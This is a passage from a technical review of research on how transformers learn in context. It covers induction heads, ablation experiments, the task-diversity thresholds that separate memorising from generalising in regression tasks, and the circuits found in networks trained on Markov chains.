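The interventions in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* show that training data can change induction heads and the benefit of a longer context together, but not that the same data improve a model's ability to infer a task from examples.

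### Adding sequences to copy

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead added copyable text. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts short snippets into the Pile. A forward snippet contains 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. In a backward snippet, the second copy is reversed. A third condition mixes both kinds.

At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural samples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Sabry and Belz trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds per condition. All conditions used the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

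The snippets made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks. On 19 short tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the two smaller models did about equally well with and without snippets, but the 1-billion-parameter model did clearly better when trained on natural text alone. Models of every size also predicted new text better when trained on natural text alone. In the smallest models, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 21.8 with natural text alone and about 26 with snippets. In the largest, it was 14.1 with natural text alone and 14.9 with snippets.

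Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably increased induction activity without reliably improving in-context learning. Their measurements, taken after training, support the claim about induction activity only for the smaller models. In those models, the snippets were associated with strong induction heads two or three layers closer to the input and slightly more heads with positive scores. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model's scores peaked higher and closer to the input, and 12 of its heads scored above zero, compared with six for forward snippets.

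Among the largest models, the one that did best on the short tasks also had the stronger induction heads, so these models are not an example of stronger heads without better in-context learning. The argument for separating the two depends on the smaller models, in which the heads changed but the scores hardly did.

The snippets may also have been poor training data for the induction circuit. Because each half has 20 tokens, the token to copy in a forward snippet is always 20 positions back. A head could learn to copy from this fixed distance without matching tokens, which would not help with natural text. Sabry and Belz measured the heads on much longer sequences, where this shortcut would not raise the scores, but they did not test whether the models had learned it.

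Backward snippets did not create a backward-copying circuit. The highest score for this kind of attention was only about 0.04 in any condition.

### Testing whether the heads carry the load

A head can have a high prefix-matching score and still contribute little to a task. To measure the contribution, Sabry and Belz removed the strongest induction head in each layer of the finished models and repeated the 19 short tasks. For comparison, they also removed one random head per layer. The table gives the relative change in average accuracy, first without the induction heads and then without the random heads:

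| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
| Forward snippets | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
| Backward snippets | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| Mixed snippets | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads in every model, and the drop was largest in the models trained on natural text. Sabry and Belz infer that models trained on natural text rely on a few heads, while training with snippets produces several heads that can replace one another.

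This is plausible for the smaller models. Singh and colleagues found similar redundancy in their small network, where removing the strongest of eight induction heads had little effect. It is less convincing at 1 billion parameters, where forward snippets led to fewer heads with positive scores. Those heads may have contributed less. The test is also noisy, since one of the random removals improved accuracy by 17%.

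### Induction heads and function vector heads

A further objection is that few-shot learning depends mostly on other heads, called function vector heads. These encode which task the examples demonstrate, such as giving a country's capital, and help the rest of the network perform it. According to Şahin and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that removing these heads harms few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads does. Yin and Steinhardt also found that the drop in loss from early to late tokens depends strongly on induction heads but is a poor guide to few-shot accuracy, which agrees with the HAPAX results.

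Induction heads could still matter as a stage in the development of other heads. Yin and Steinhardt observed that some heads with high prefix-matching scores early in training later took on other roles in in-context learning. Their evidence is correlational, and HAPAX offers a more direct test. Function vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them harmed abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Function vector heads can therefore form without a large set of strong induction heads. However, HAPAX did not eliminate prefix matching completely, so a weak form of it may still help them form.

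Removal experiments also suggest that induction heads matter in finished models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, which Sabry and Belz cite, reports that removing a small share of the strongest induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, and also reduced it on ordinary language tasks. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's results, because function vector heads can matter more on average while induction heads remain important for tasks that depend on matching patterns.

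The two kinds of few-shot learning may also share parts of a circuit. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero. The same kind of removal reduced accuracy much less in the HAPAX model, and less still in the stricter version. Ordinary pretraining seems to make few-shot learning depend on a component that induction heads also use, even though a model can learn many of the same tasks without that dependence.

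## How many different tasks the training data must contain

Few-shot learning is most useful when a model can do tasks that its training data did not contain. Whether a network learns to do this depends partly on task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in its training sequences. The number of characters in the Omniglot experiments was one form of task diversity. Much later research uses linear regression because researchers can calculate the best possible predictions exactly, both for a network that has stored its training tasks and for one that can solve any task of the same kind.

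### Regression from examples in the context

In in-context linear regression, every sequence has a hidden vector *w* of *d* numbers, which is the task. The sequence lists random inputs $x_i$ with their targets

$$y_i = w\cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The network has to predict each target from the pairs before it. Before training, the experimenters draw a pool of *M* vectors from a normal distribution. Every training sequence then uses one vector from the pool, with new inputs and new noise. Here *M* is the task diversity.

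A network that has stored the pool can check how well each stored vector fits the examples. The best predictor for training sequences averages the stored vectors, with more weight on those that fit better:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\, w^{(m)},\qquad p_m \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - w^{(m)}\cdot x_i\big)^2\Big).$$

This memorising predictor does use the context, but only to identify a vector it already has. The alternative is ridge regression, which calculates a vector from the examples alone:

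$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

The rows of *X* are the inputs, and *y* lists the targets. Ridge regression finds the vector that fits the examples best, with a slight pull towards zero. It is the best predictor when the hidden vector can be any draw from the normal distribution.

Suppose that *d* = 2, the noise variance is 0.25, and the pool contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1). The context shows the targets for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and these targets happen to have no noise. The query is (2, 1).

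If the hidden vector is (1, 0), the targets are 1 and 0. The first stored vector fits perfectly, while the second has a squared error of 2 and so gets $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, times as much weight. If the hidden vector is (1, 1), which is not in the pool, both targets are 1. The stored vectors now fit equally badly, so the memorising predictor returns their average, (0.5, 0.5). Ridge regression gives (0.8, 0.8).

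| Hidden vector | Correct answer | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the pool | 2 | 1.98 | 1.60 |
| (1, 1), not in the pool | 3 | 1.50 | 2.40 |

More examples help only ridge regression with the new vector. If each example appears four times, ridge regression gives 2.82, but the memorising predictor still gives 1.50.

### The threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on this problem and compared them with both predictors. They used eight dimensions, up to 16 examples per context and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main transformer had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences in a standard run.

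With pools of up to about 64 vectors, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, with accurate predictions for vectors in the pool and poor ones for new vectors. With larger pools, its predictions moved gradually towards those of ridge regression. It then did much better than the memorising predictor on new vectors and somewhat worse on vectors in the pool.

To find a sharper boundary, Raventós and colleagues kept the pool fixed and trained on more sequences. More training on the same vectors should favour memorising, and it did for pools of up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) vectors. From $2^{15}$ (32,768) vectors, it brought the predictions closer to ridge regression. The boundary was in the same place whether they doubled the batch size or the number of steps. In a standard run with 32,768 vectors, each appeared in about 3,900 sequences, so the network had many chances to learn it.

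The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the dimension, from about $2^{14}$ with 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ with 16 and $2^{16}$ with 32. For the memorising predictor to handle new vectors, the pool would have to cover the space densely, and the size needed for that grows exponentially with the dimension, much faster than the threshold did. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate.

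A smaller transformer, with four layers and half the width, had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$. Training it four times as long did not change this. Adding layers to it or widening it raised its threshold, but widening the main transformer had no effect. By a rough count, the main transformer has eight times as many weights as the small one, and its threshold is also eight times as high. That would fit a limit on storage, but widening the main transformer should then have raised its threshold too.

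### What "non-Bayesian" means

A Bayesian predictor starts with prior probabilities for the possible tasks and updates them with each example. Xie and colleagues had proposed that language models learn in context this way, with a prior that comes from their training data. When the pool of training tasks is finite, that prior gives the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues call in-context learning above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network departs from this predictor, even though matching it would lower the training loss. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but its prior covers all vectors, not only those in the pool.

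They also tested whether the network might have memorised the pool only approximately. They replaced each stored vector in the memorising predictor with a cloud of nearby vectors, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor.

### A race between memorising and copying

It is not obvious why a network would learn anything else if memorising gives a lower loss. One explanation is Reddy's earlier proposal of a race between copying and memorising. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested this on a simplified version of the Omniglot task in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*.

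Each of *K* random items had a fixed label, +1 or −1. A context contained *n* labelled items, usually 100, and the query repeated one of them. Each item shared a token with its label, so a single attention layer could copy the label from the context without a previous-token head. The MLP after that layer could memorise the labels. The network memorised labels when *K* was well below about 10,000 and copied them from the context when *K* was well above that number.

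To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy treated the attention head and the MLP as separate circuits whose outputs add up. The head has two adjustable numbers, $\beta$ for how strongly it matches the query to identical items, and *w* for how much the retrieved label affects the answer. Early in training, they change at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c(t)}{n}\big(e^{\beta}-c_2 w\big),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c(t)}{n}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

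Here *c*(*t*) is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ lies between 0 and 1. At the start, *c* is about ½, and it falls as the MLP memorises, which slows the head's learning. If the MLP memorises everything before the head learns to copy, *c* reaches zero and copying never develops. The head hardly affects the MLP until copying works.

With nothing to memorise, the head needs a time proportional to *n*. In separate experiments with the MLP alone, the time needed to memorise grew as $K^{0.7}$, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. The threshold $K^*$ is the number of items at which the two times are equal:

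$$K^* \propto n^{1/0.7} \approx n^{1.43}.$$

Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 when they varied the context length in the full network. This is a demanding test because the predicted value came from an MLP with no attention and no context.

The theory also predicts that small differences in the starting value of $\beta$ have large effects on when copying develops. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold, varying only the random seed. The networks learned to copy either fairly early or not at all, with few cases in between.

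The MLP alone could memorise up to 50,000 items, about five times the threshold, so capacity did not set the threshold in this network. Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that it could in other networks. They also point out that a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 or less can have the same effect as limited capacity, because rare items keep *c* above zero.

### A threshold that grows with the dimension

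A network may also generalise because it cannot represent the memorising predictor. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for regression. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, and in the paper's simplified version the network does little more than average $y_i x_i over the context and multiply the result by a learned matrix with about $d^2$ entries. The matrix cannot store the pool vectors individually, but it can give more weight to the directions in which they lie.

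They measured the gap *g* between the error on new vectors and the error on pool vectors. A network that relies on its pool has a large gap, while ridge regression has none. With $\kappa = M/d$, the gap for very long contexts and a very large number of training sequences is

$$g = \begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\Big(1+\dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,r\Big) & \kappa<1\\[2mm] 0 & \kappa>1,\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance and *r* compares the amount of training data with the context length. The gap therefore closes once the pool has as many vectors as there are dimensions. The factor $1-\kappa$ suggests why. A pool of *M* vectors spans at most *M* directions, and training gives the network no information about tasks in the remaining $d-M$.

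With contexts of realistic length, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\kappa$ for large pools rather than vanishing at $\kappa = 1$, but it still shrinks much faster than for the memorising predictor. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, though simulations agree with it. Lu and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer, with two softmax attention layers and MLPs, at *d* = 20, 40 and 80. The gap depended on *M*/*d* in nearly the same way for all three and approached zero slightly below $\kappa = 1$.

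Lu and colleagues found a threshold of about one task vector per dimension, while Raventós and colleagues found one of about 2,000 per dimension. The first threshold is where a network starts doing about as well on new tasks as on old ones, and the second is where further training stops favouring memorisation. The networks also differed greatly in how much they could memorise. The simple linear attention that Lu and colleagues studied cannot store separate vectors at all, while the eight-layer transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained can store many.

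### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the transition as a trade-off between how well a predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task like Nguyen and Reddy's, and on a task with balls drawn from urns. In the urn task, the general solution counts the balls of each colour drawn so far and adds one to each count. The memorising predictor compares the counts with the urns it has stored.

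They modelled a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The memorising predictor has the weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, with

$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{\,1-a}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(C_{\text{mem}}^{\,b}-C_{\text{gen}}^{\,b}\big).$$

In the first term, *t* is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. In the second, *C* is a predictor's complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing its code and stored data as far as they could. The code for ridge regression is the same length for every pool, but the memorising predictor has to store the whole pool.

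A larger pool favours the general solution because it makes the memorising predictor more complex. It also shrinks $\Delta L$, because a larger pool more closely resembles the full range of tasks. More training favours memorising, because the first term grows with *t*.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three constants $\gamma$, *a* and *b* to each set of 11 training runs. Across 72 sets with different contexts, dimensions and network widths, the predicted weights correlated at .98 or higher with the networks' measured position between the two predictors. Networks with wider MLPs had a smaller fitted *b*, which means a weaker penalty on complexity and more memorising. Raventós and colleagues similarly found higher thresholds when they enlarged their small transformer.

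The formula describes behaviour very well but does not identify its cause. A race between circuits would produce much the same pattern, because larger pools take longer to memorise. The complexity estimate also failed in three classification conditions with 16 dimensions, where Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the code size of the general solution by five to get a good fit. Speed and capacity can both matter in the same network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports two thresholds for transformers trained on Markov chains, a lower one due to speed and a higher one due to limits on what the network can represent.

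### Does the threshold hold however long training lasts?

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that, above the threshold, a network only gets closer to ridge regression. Their networks trained on 256 or 512 regression tasks generalised throughout 100,000 steps, but their predictions moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, and approached the memorising one faster. They conclude that the networks would probably memorise eventually.

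The measurements show that distance from ridge regression alone gives an incomplete picture. The networks were still approaching ridge regression when training stopped, so the measurements do not show a reversal. The pools were also far smaller than the 32,768 vectors in Raventós and colleagues' main experiment, though thresholds vary with the network and the training setup. The formula allows an exception when the pool is so dense that the two predictors give nearly the same answers, because $\Delta L$ is then close to zero and the time until memorising wins can approach infinity.

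Wurgaft and colleagues also object to the term "non-Bayesian". They regard a network as approximately Bayesian, with a prior over predictors as well as over tasks, if it prefers simple predictors at first and gives up that preference only as evidence accumulates. The two groups mostly disagree about which prior to assume, since both observed the same departure from the memorising predictor.

### Tasks outside the training range

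In these experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the pool. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a whole region out of training. Their hidden vectors had ten dimensions and length 1, so they lay on the surface of a sphere. The training vectors all lay within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, a region called a cap. The test vectors came from narrow bands at every angle from that direction, up to 180°.

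Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new vectors inside the cap but worse outside it. At about 120° and above, they did nearly equally well everywhere on the sphere, including the part excluded from training. With noisy targets, this change occurred at about 135°.

These caps cover more of the sphere than their angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it and a 135° cap more than 99%. A 90° cap covers half of the sphere, and the networks trained on it did not generalise fully to the other half. Test vectors at 175° were still at least 55° away from anything in a 120° cap. A Bayesian predictor with the cap as its prior gives these vectors zero probability, however many examples it sees, and the transformers outperformed it.

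Specialising also has an advantage: when the context contained few examples, networks trained on small caps were more accurate inside their cap than ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about the hidden vector.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both the size of the cap and the number of training vectors, in 480 networks. Networks trained on few vectors failed on new ones even inside the cap. Networks trained on many vectors generalised to the whole sphere if the cap was large, but only within the cap if it was small. Training on many similar tasks therefore did not make up for a narrow range.

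All of these tasks were linear functions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that a GPT-2 model could struggle with types of function absent from its training. The model behaved as if it chose a type of function it had seen in training and fitted that to the examples. The two results are compatible because a new direction on the sphere is still a linear task.

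### Varying the distance to the earlier occurrence

Diversity also affects whether a network forms an induction head or learns a shortcut. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which each training sequence has $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger token, an output token, $\ell$ more irrelevant tokens, and the trigger again. The network must then give the output token.

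An induction head solves this by finding the earlier trigger. But because the two stretches of irrelevant tokens are equally long, the network can also find the answer from position alone. With $\ell = 10$, the second trigger is always at position 23 and the output token at position 12, so the network can learn to copy from position 12 whenever it is at position 23. If $\ell$ varies, the network can still get every training sequence right by learning one such rule for each length.

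An induction head and the positional rule give different outputs on test sequences whose two stretches of irrelevant tokens differ in length. With 5 irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and 15 between the triggers, the second trigger is still at position 23, but the output token is at position 7. An induction head copies that token, while the positional rule copies an irrelevant token from position 12.

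If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with length $\ell$, the outcome depends on the max-sum ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

*R* is 1 for a single length. It falls to 0.14 if all lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common, and to 0.04 for lengths from 10 to 109. Using longer lengths also helps somewhat, since *R* is 0.10 for lengths from 100 to 109, but the sequences then take more compute to process.

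Kawata and colleagues proved that the network generalises to unequal stretches if *R* is below a threshold proportional to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, where $N_{\text{trg}}$ is the number of possible triggers. Above a second threshold of the same order, it fails on some of these sequences. Attention is uniform at the start of training, so longer sequences contribute less to the first updates, which explains the division by $\ell$. These updates strengthen a positional rule only through sequences of its own length, but they strengthen the matching of a particular trigger through sequences of any length that contain it. Varied distances therefore weaken the positional shortcut, and more triggers weaken the induction head.

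The proof covers a one-layer network that receives the identity of the previous token as part of its input, so it addresses the matching step but not how a previous-token head forms. It also assumes that each weight matrix gets only one large update. In experiments, Kawata and colleagues saw a similar switch under standard training when they widened the range of distances. The result supports the concern that Sabry and Belz's forward snippets could teach a network to copy from a fixed distance.

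### When extra examples add little evidence

Regression experiments usually draw every input independently, but neighbouring parts of real sequences tend to resemble each other. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, calculated how much this reduces the value of a long context. If $K_{ab}$ is the correlation between the inputs at positions *a* and *b*, a context of $\ell$ correlated examples is worth as much to linear attention as a shorter context of

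$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell,\qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2,$$

independent examples, where $\rho$ is again the noise variance. With independent inputs, $k_2$ is 1 and nothing is lost. Suppose instead that neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.82, which falls off exponentially with distance as $e^{-|a-b|/5}$. Then $k_2$ is about 5, and with little noise, 100 examples are worth about 20. An input that nearly repeats the one before it tests the hidden vector in nearly the same direction and reveals little else about it.

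The loss is smaller with more noise, because even similar inputs help average out errors in the targets. At a noise variance of 1, the same 100 examples are worth about 34. The formula assumes that correlations fade over a distance much shorter than the context, so its predictions can fail when correlations persist across most of the context.

It also assumes that the query is unrelated to the examples. Letey and colleagues found that the error fell in every architecture they tested when the query resembled the inputs just before it. The improvement was modest with linear attention and much larger with softmax attention, probably because softmax attention can give most of its weight to the examples closest to the query.

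## Memorising and generalising circuits in networks trained on Markov chains

Regression experiments show when a network stops relying on stored tasks, but they reveal little about the circuits behind each solution. Markov chains are better suited to studying these circuits because they produce sequences of discrete tokens, as text does, and a form of induction head can predict these sequences almost optimally. Researchers have used Markov chains to trace both a generalising circuit and a memorising one, and to test what determines which one a network uses.

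### Predicting a chain from counts

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between a fixed set of states. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state, and a transition matrix lists these probabilities. Here is one for a chain with three states:

| Current state | Next state A | Next state B | Next state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 50% |
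| C | 80% | 10% | 10% |

In the long run, this chain spends about 38% of its time in A, 37% in B and 25% in C. These shares are its stationary distribution.

Suppose a network reads the sequence

A B C A B A B C A

and has to predict the next state without knowing the matrix. The simplest method uses single counts. A occurs four times, B three times and C twice. Adding one to each count, so that no state gets a probability of zero, gives 5/12 (42%) for A, 33% for B and 25% for C. This is close to the stationary distribution but ignores the fact that the current state is A.

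Pair counts use that fact. If state *j* has followed state *i* in $c_{ij}$ cases, out of $N_i$ transitions from *i*, and there are *k* states, the estimate is

$$\hat T_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

In the example, all three transitions from A lead to B, so the estimate for B is (3 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 67%, which is much closer to the true 80%.

### A new chain in every sequence

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences 100 states long, mostly from Markov chains with two or three states. Every sequence came from a new random chain, so the networks had no transition matrices to memorise.

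The networks first gave every state the same probability, then predicted from counts of single states, and after a long plateau switched abruptly to counts of state pairs. One-layer networks never learned to use pair counts, even with eight times as much training.

Attention patterns changed along with the predictions. Attention was uniform at first, but by the end of training the first layer contained a previous-token head, and the second layer attended to every state that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the example above, it would attend to the three Bs. Averaging over these states gives the share of each successor, so the circuit estimates probabilities instead of copying a single token. Edelman and colleagues call this circuit a statistical induction head.

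When the next state depended on the last two states, networks with three heads per layer also learned in stages. They first guessed uniformly, then predicted from counts of single states, then of pairs, and finally of triples. Networks with one head per layer did no better than predictions based on pair counts.

Single counts lower the loss early, but they may also make networks slower to learn pair counts, which predict better. To test this, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on two-state chains in which both states are about equally common in the long run, so single counts carry almost no information. These networks learned pair counts much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. However, by a rough calculation, pair counts improve on single counts by about 0.19 nats per prediction in these chains, compared with 0.08 nats in the original ones. Some of the speed-up may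 therefore come from a stronger training signal.

An analysis of a simplified network suggests that the second layer starts to develop before the first. The first gradient step moves the second layer towards matching identical states, but the previous position does not stand out in the first layer until the second step. Muşat and colleagues derived the same order for their recall task. The analysis also predicts that, as a side effect, the first layer temporarily attends to positions three or five steps back as well as one, and this pattern did appear in the transformers.

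### A fixed pool of chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) made memorising possible by fixing a pool of 4 to 2,048 chains before training. Each chain had ten states, and each training sequence was 512 states long and came from one chain in the pool.

A network can now store the transition matrices and use the context to identify the right one. If $T^{(m)}$ is the matrix of chain *m*, *i* is the current state and all chains are equally common, the best prediction of this kind is

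$$\hat\pi_j = \sum_m p_m\,T^{(m)}_{ij},\qquad p_m \propto \prod_t T^{(m)}_{s_{t-1}s_t},$$

where $s_t$ is the state at position *t*. Like the memorising predictor for regression, it averages stored solutions according to how well they fit the context. A cruder version ignores the order of the states and compares only their frequencies with each chain's stationary distribution.

Suppose that the pool contains the three-state chain above and a second chain in which every transition has a probability of one third. The eight transitions in the example sequence are 215 times as probable under the first chain, so pair counts identify it almost with certainty. The state frequencies alone are only 1.3 times as probable under the first chain. The four strategies then give these probabilities that B comes next:

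| Strategy | Information from the context | Information from the weights | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising, single counts | Frequency of each state | None | 33% |
| Generalising, pair counts | Successors of the current state | None | 67% |
| Memorising, single counts | Which chain fits the state frequencies | Transition matrices | 60% |
| Memorising, pair counts | Which chain fits the transitions | Transition matrices | 80% |

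Memorising with pair counts gives the true probability here because it takes less evidence to identify which of two chains produced a sequence than to estimate a transition matrix. But for a chain outside the pool, it would retrieve the wrong matrix.

Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart. The first shuffles the states in the context, which disrupts the pair counts but not the single counts, so it mainly harms the predictions of a network that uses pairs. The second gives the network a sequence from a new chain. If the network's predictions resemble the chains in its training pool more than an equally large set of unfamiliar chains, it is relying on stored transition matrices.

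In the tests, the training runs fell into four regions, or phases, one for each strategy. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly once the training pool reached about 64 chains, and networks trained on larger pools predicted new and stored chains almost equally well. With medium-sized pools, the networks first memorised, then generalised, then slowly went back to memorising.

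A weighted average of the four strategies reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly. Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only chains from the pool, but the same weights predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. The training loss did not always show these changes, and sometimes fell smoothly while the mixture of strategies shifted.

The boundaries between phases depended on the network and the data. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it generalised from pair counts, which Park and colleagues attribute to faster memorising. With two-state chains, the phase of generalising from pair counts almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains in the pool. Such a chain has only two free probabilities, so a pool of that size covers nearly every possibility, and memorising and generalising from pair counts become hard to distinguish.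 When each token represented a whole transition, the network could count pairs without a previous-token head, and the phase of memorising from single counts disappeared.

### A circuit that recognises the chain

Gibson, Cui and Reddy repeated this experiment to find the circuit behind each phase. Their transformer had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and read up to 256 states from ten-state chains. They varied the size of the pool from 8 to 1,024 chains and trained for a million steps.

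To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph with 23 connections between its components. They replaced the vector passing along one connection with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. Each phase depended on a small subset of the connections.

In both single-count circuits, the first attention layer averages the whole sequence. The generalising circuit's first MLP then converts this average directly into a prediction, while the memorising circuit uses both MLPs to combine the average with the current state and retrieve a stored matrix.

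In both pair-count circuits, the first attention layer attends to the previous state. In the second layer, the generalising circuit, a statistical induction head, attends only to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, while the memorising circuit spreads its attention over the whole sequence. A previous-token head is therefore not evidence of an induction head, since memorising can also require a previous-token head.

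Gibson and colleagues call the memorising circuit a task recognition head. It works in three steps:

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a task vector $\varphi_n$, which identifies the chain. The second MLP, $\psi$, combines the task vector with the current state $s_n$ and predicts the next state.

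The first MLP is essential because the pair vector must be a nonlinear function of the two states. If the pair vector were the sum of one vector for the previous state and another for the current state, its average would depend only on how often each state occurred, not on which states occurred together. An induction head avoids this problem because its attention selects the relevant pairs before averaging them.

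### Swapping the task vector

If the task vector identifies the chain, replacing it should make the network use a different transition matrix. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then ran it on a sequence from another chain, replacing that layer's output with the saved output.

The network continued from the current state of the second sequence but used the first chain's transition matrix. For example, if the vector came from the three-state chain above and the second sequence ended in C, the network would give A a probability of about 80%, whatever usually followed C in the second sequence. The same kind of swap worked for the circuit that memorises from single counts, where the vector comes from the first attention layer.

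Other measurements also suggest that the task vector represents which stored chain fits the context, rather than a summary of the context's transitions. During training, task vectors from different chains separated into distinct clusters, and the information they carried about the chain's identity approached the maximum possible. A linear decoder could read that identity from the vectors better than it could read the pair counts, as long as the pool was not too large for the network's vectors.

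The traced circuit is less complete for larger pools. With 64 or 128 chains, the network needed many more connections than the simple circuit contains to keep its performance. Swapping the task vector still worked, so the main mechanism was the same, but the components depended on one another in additional ways.

### The first threshold, at about 94 chains

All the networks began by generalising from single counts. Those trained on small pools of chains went on to memorise, first from single counts and gradually from pairs, while those trained on larger pools formed an induction head instead. The boundary between small and larger pools was at about 94 chains, consistent with the abrupt change that Park and colleagues saw at about 64.

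Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, which is near the boundary, varying only the random seed. Some networks formed the induction head early, while the others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

They explain this as a race like the one that Nguyen and Reddy proposed for labelled items, here between the induction head and the circuit that memorises from single counts. Suppose that the network's prediction is a mixture of the predictions of two circuits, *a* and *b*:

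$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ when circuit *a* predicts better than circuit *b*. The gradient for circuit *a* is proportional to $\vartheta$ and the gradient for circuit *b* to $1-\vartheta$, so the circuit that predicts better slows the other's development. Adding chains to the training pool slows memorising but hardly affects how fast the induction head develops, so the network ends up relying on the induction head when the pool is large enough.

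Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation with two interventions, each of which changed the speed of one circuit. First, they reduced the gradient for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size, without changing what the network computed. This slowed the induction head but not the single-count memorising circuit, which does not use that attention pattern, and the threshold roughly doubled. Second, they gave the last MLP a vector that identified the correct chain. This made memorising faster, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

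The first intervention is the stronger evidence because it left the architecture and the data unchanged, so limited storage capacity cannot explain the shift. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorising, but it also removes the errors that come from confusing one chain with another.

In ordinary training too, the threshold may depend on more than speed. As the pool grows, more chains have similar state frequencies, so even a perfect single-count memoriser makes worse predictions. At some pool size, an ideal pair-count generaliser starts to predict better than the memoriser.

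### The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains

Above the first threshold, the induction head forms but may not last. Memorising from pairs still gives a lower training loss, because it needs less context. In calculations with 128 chains, memorising from pairs came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while pair-count generalising needed about 10,000 to do comparably well, far more than the 256 in each training sequence.

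With medium-sized pools, the network therefore formed an induction head, generalised for a time and then slowly shifted to the task recognition head. In-context learning also fades in image-label tasks, where networks come to rely on stored labels instead.

The larger the pool, the longer the induction head lasted. Gibson and colleagues measured the interval $\Delta\tau$ from its formation until the training loss fell below that of an ideal pair-count generaliser, which is possible only with some memorising. For a pool of *K* chains, the interval followed

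$$\Delta\tau \propto (K_2^*-K)^{-2},\qquad K_2^* \approx 7{,}000,$$

apart from an added offset. If this pattern continues, the interval becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains, and in larger pools the network generalises permanently.

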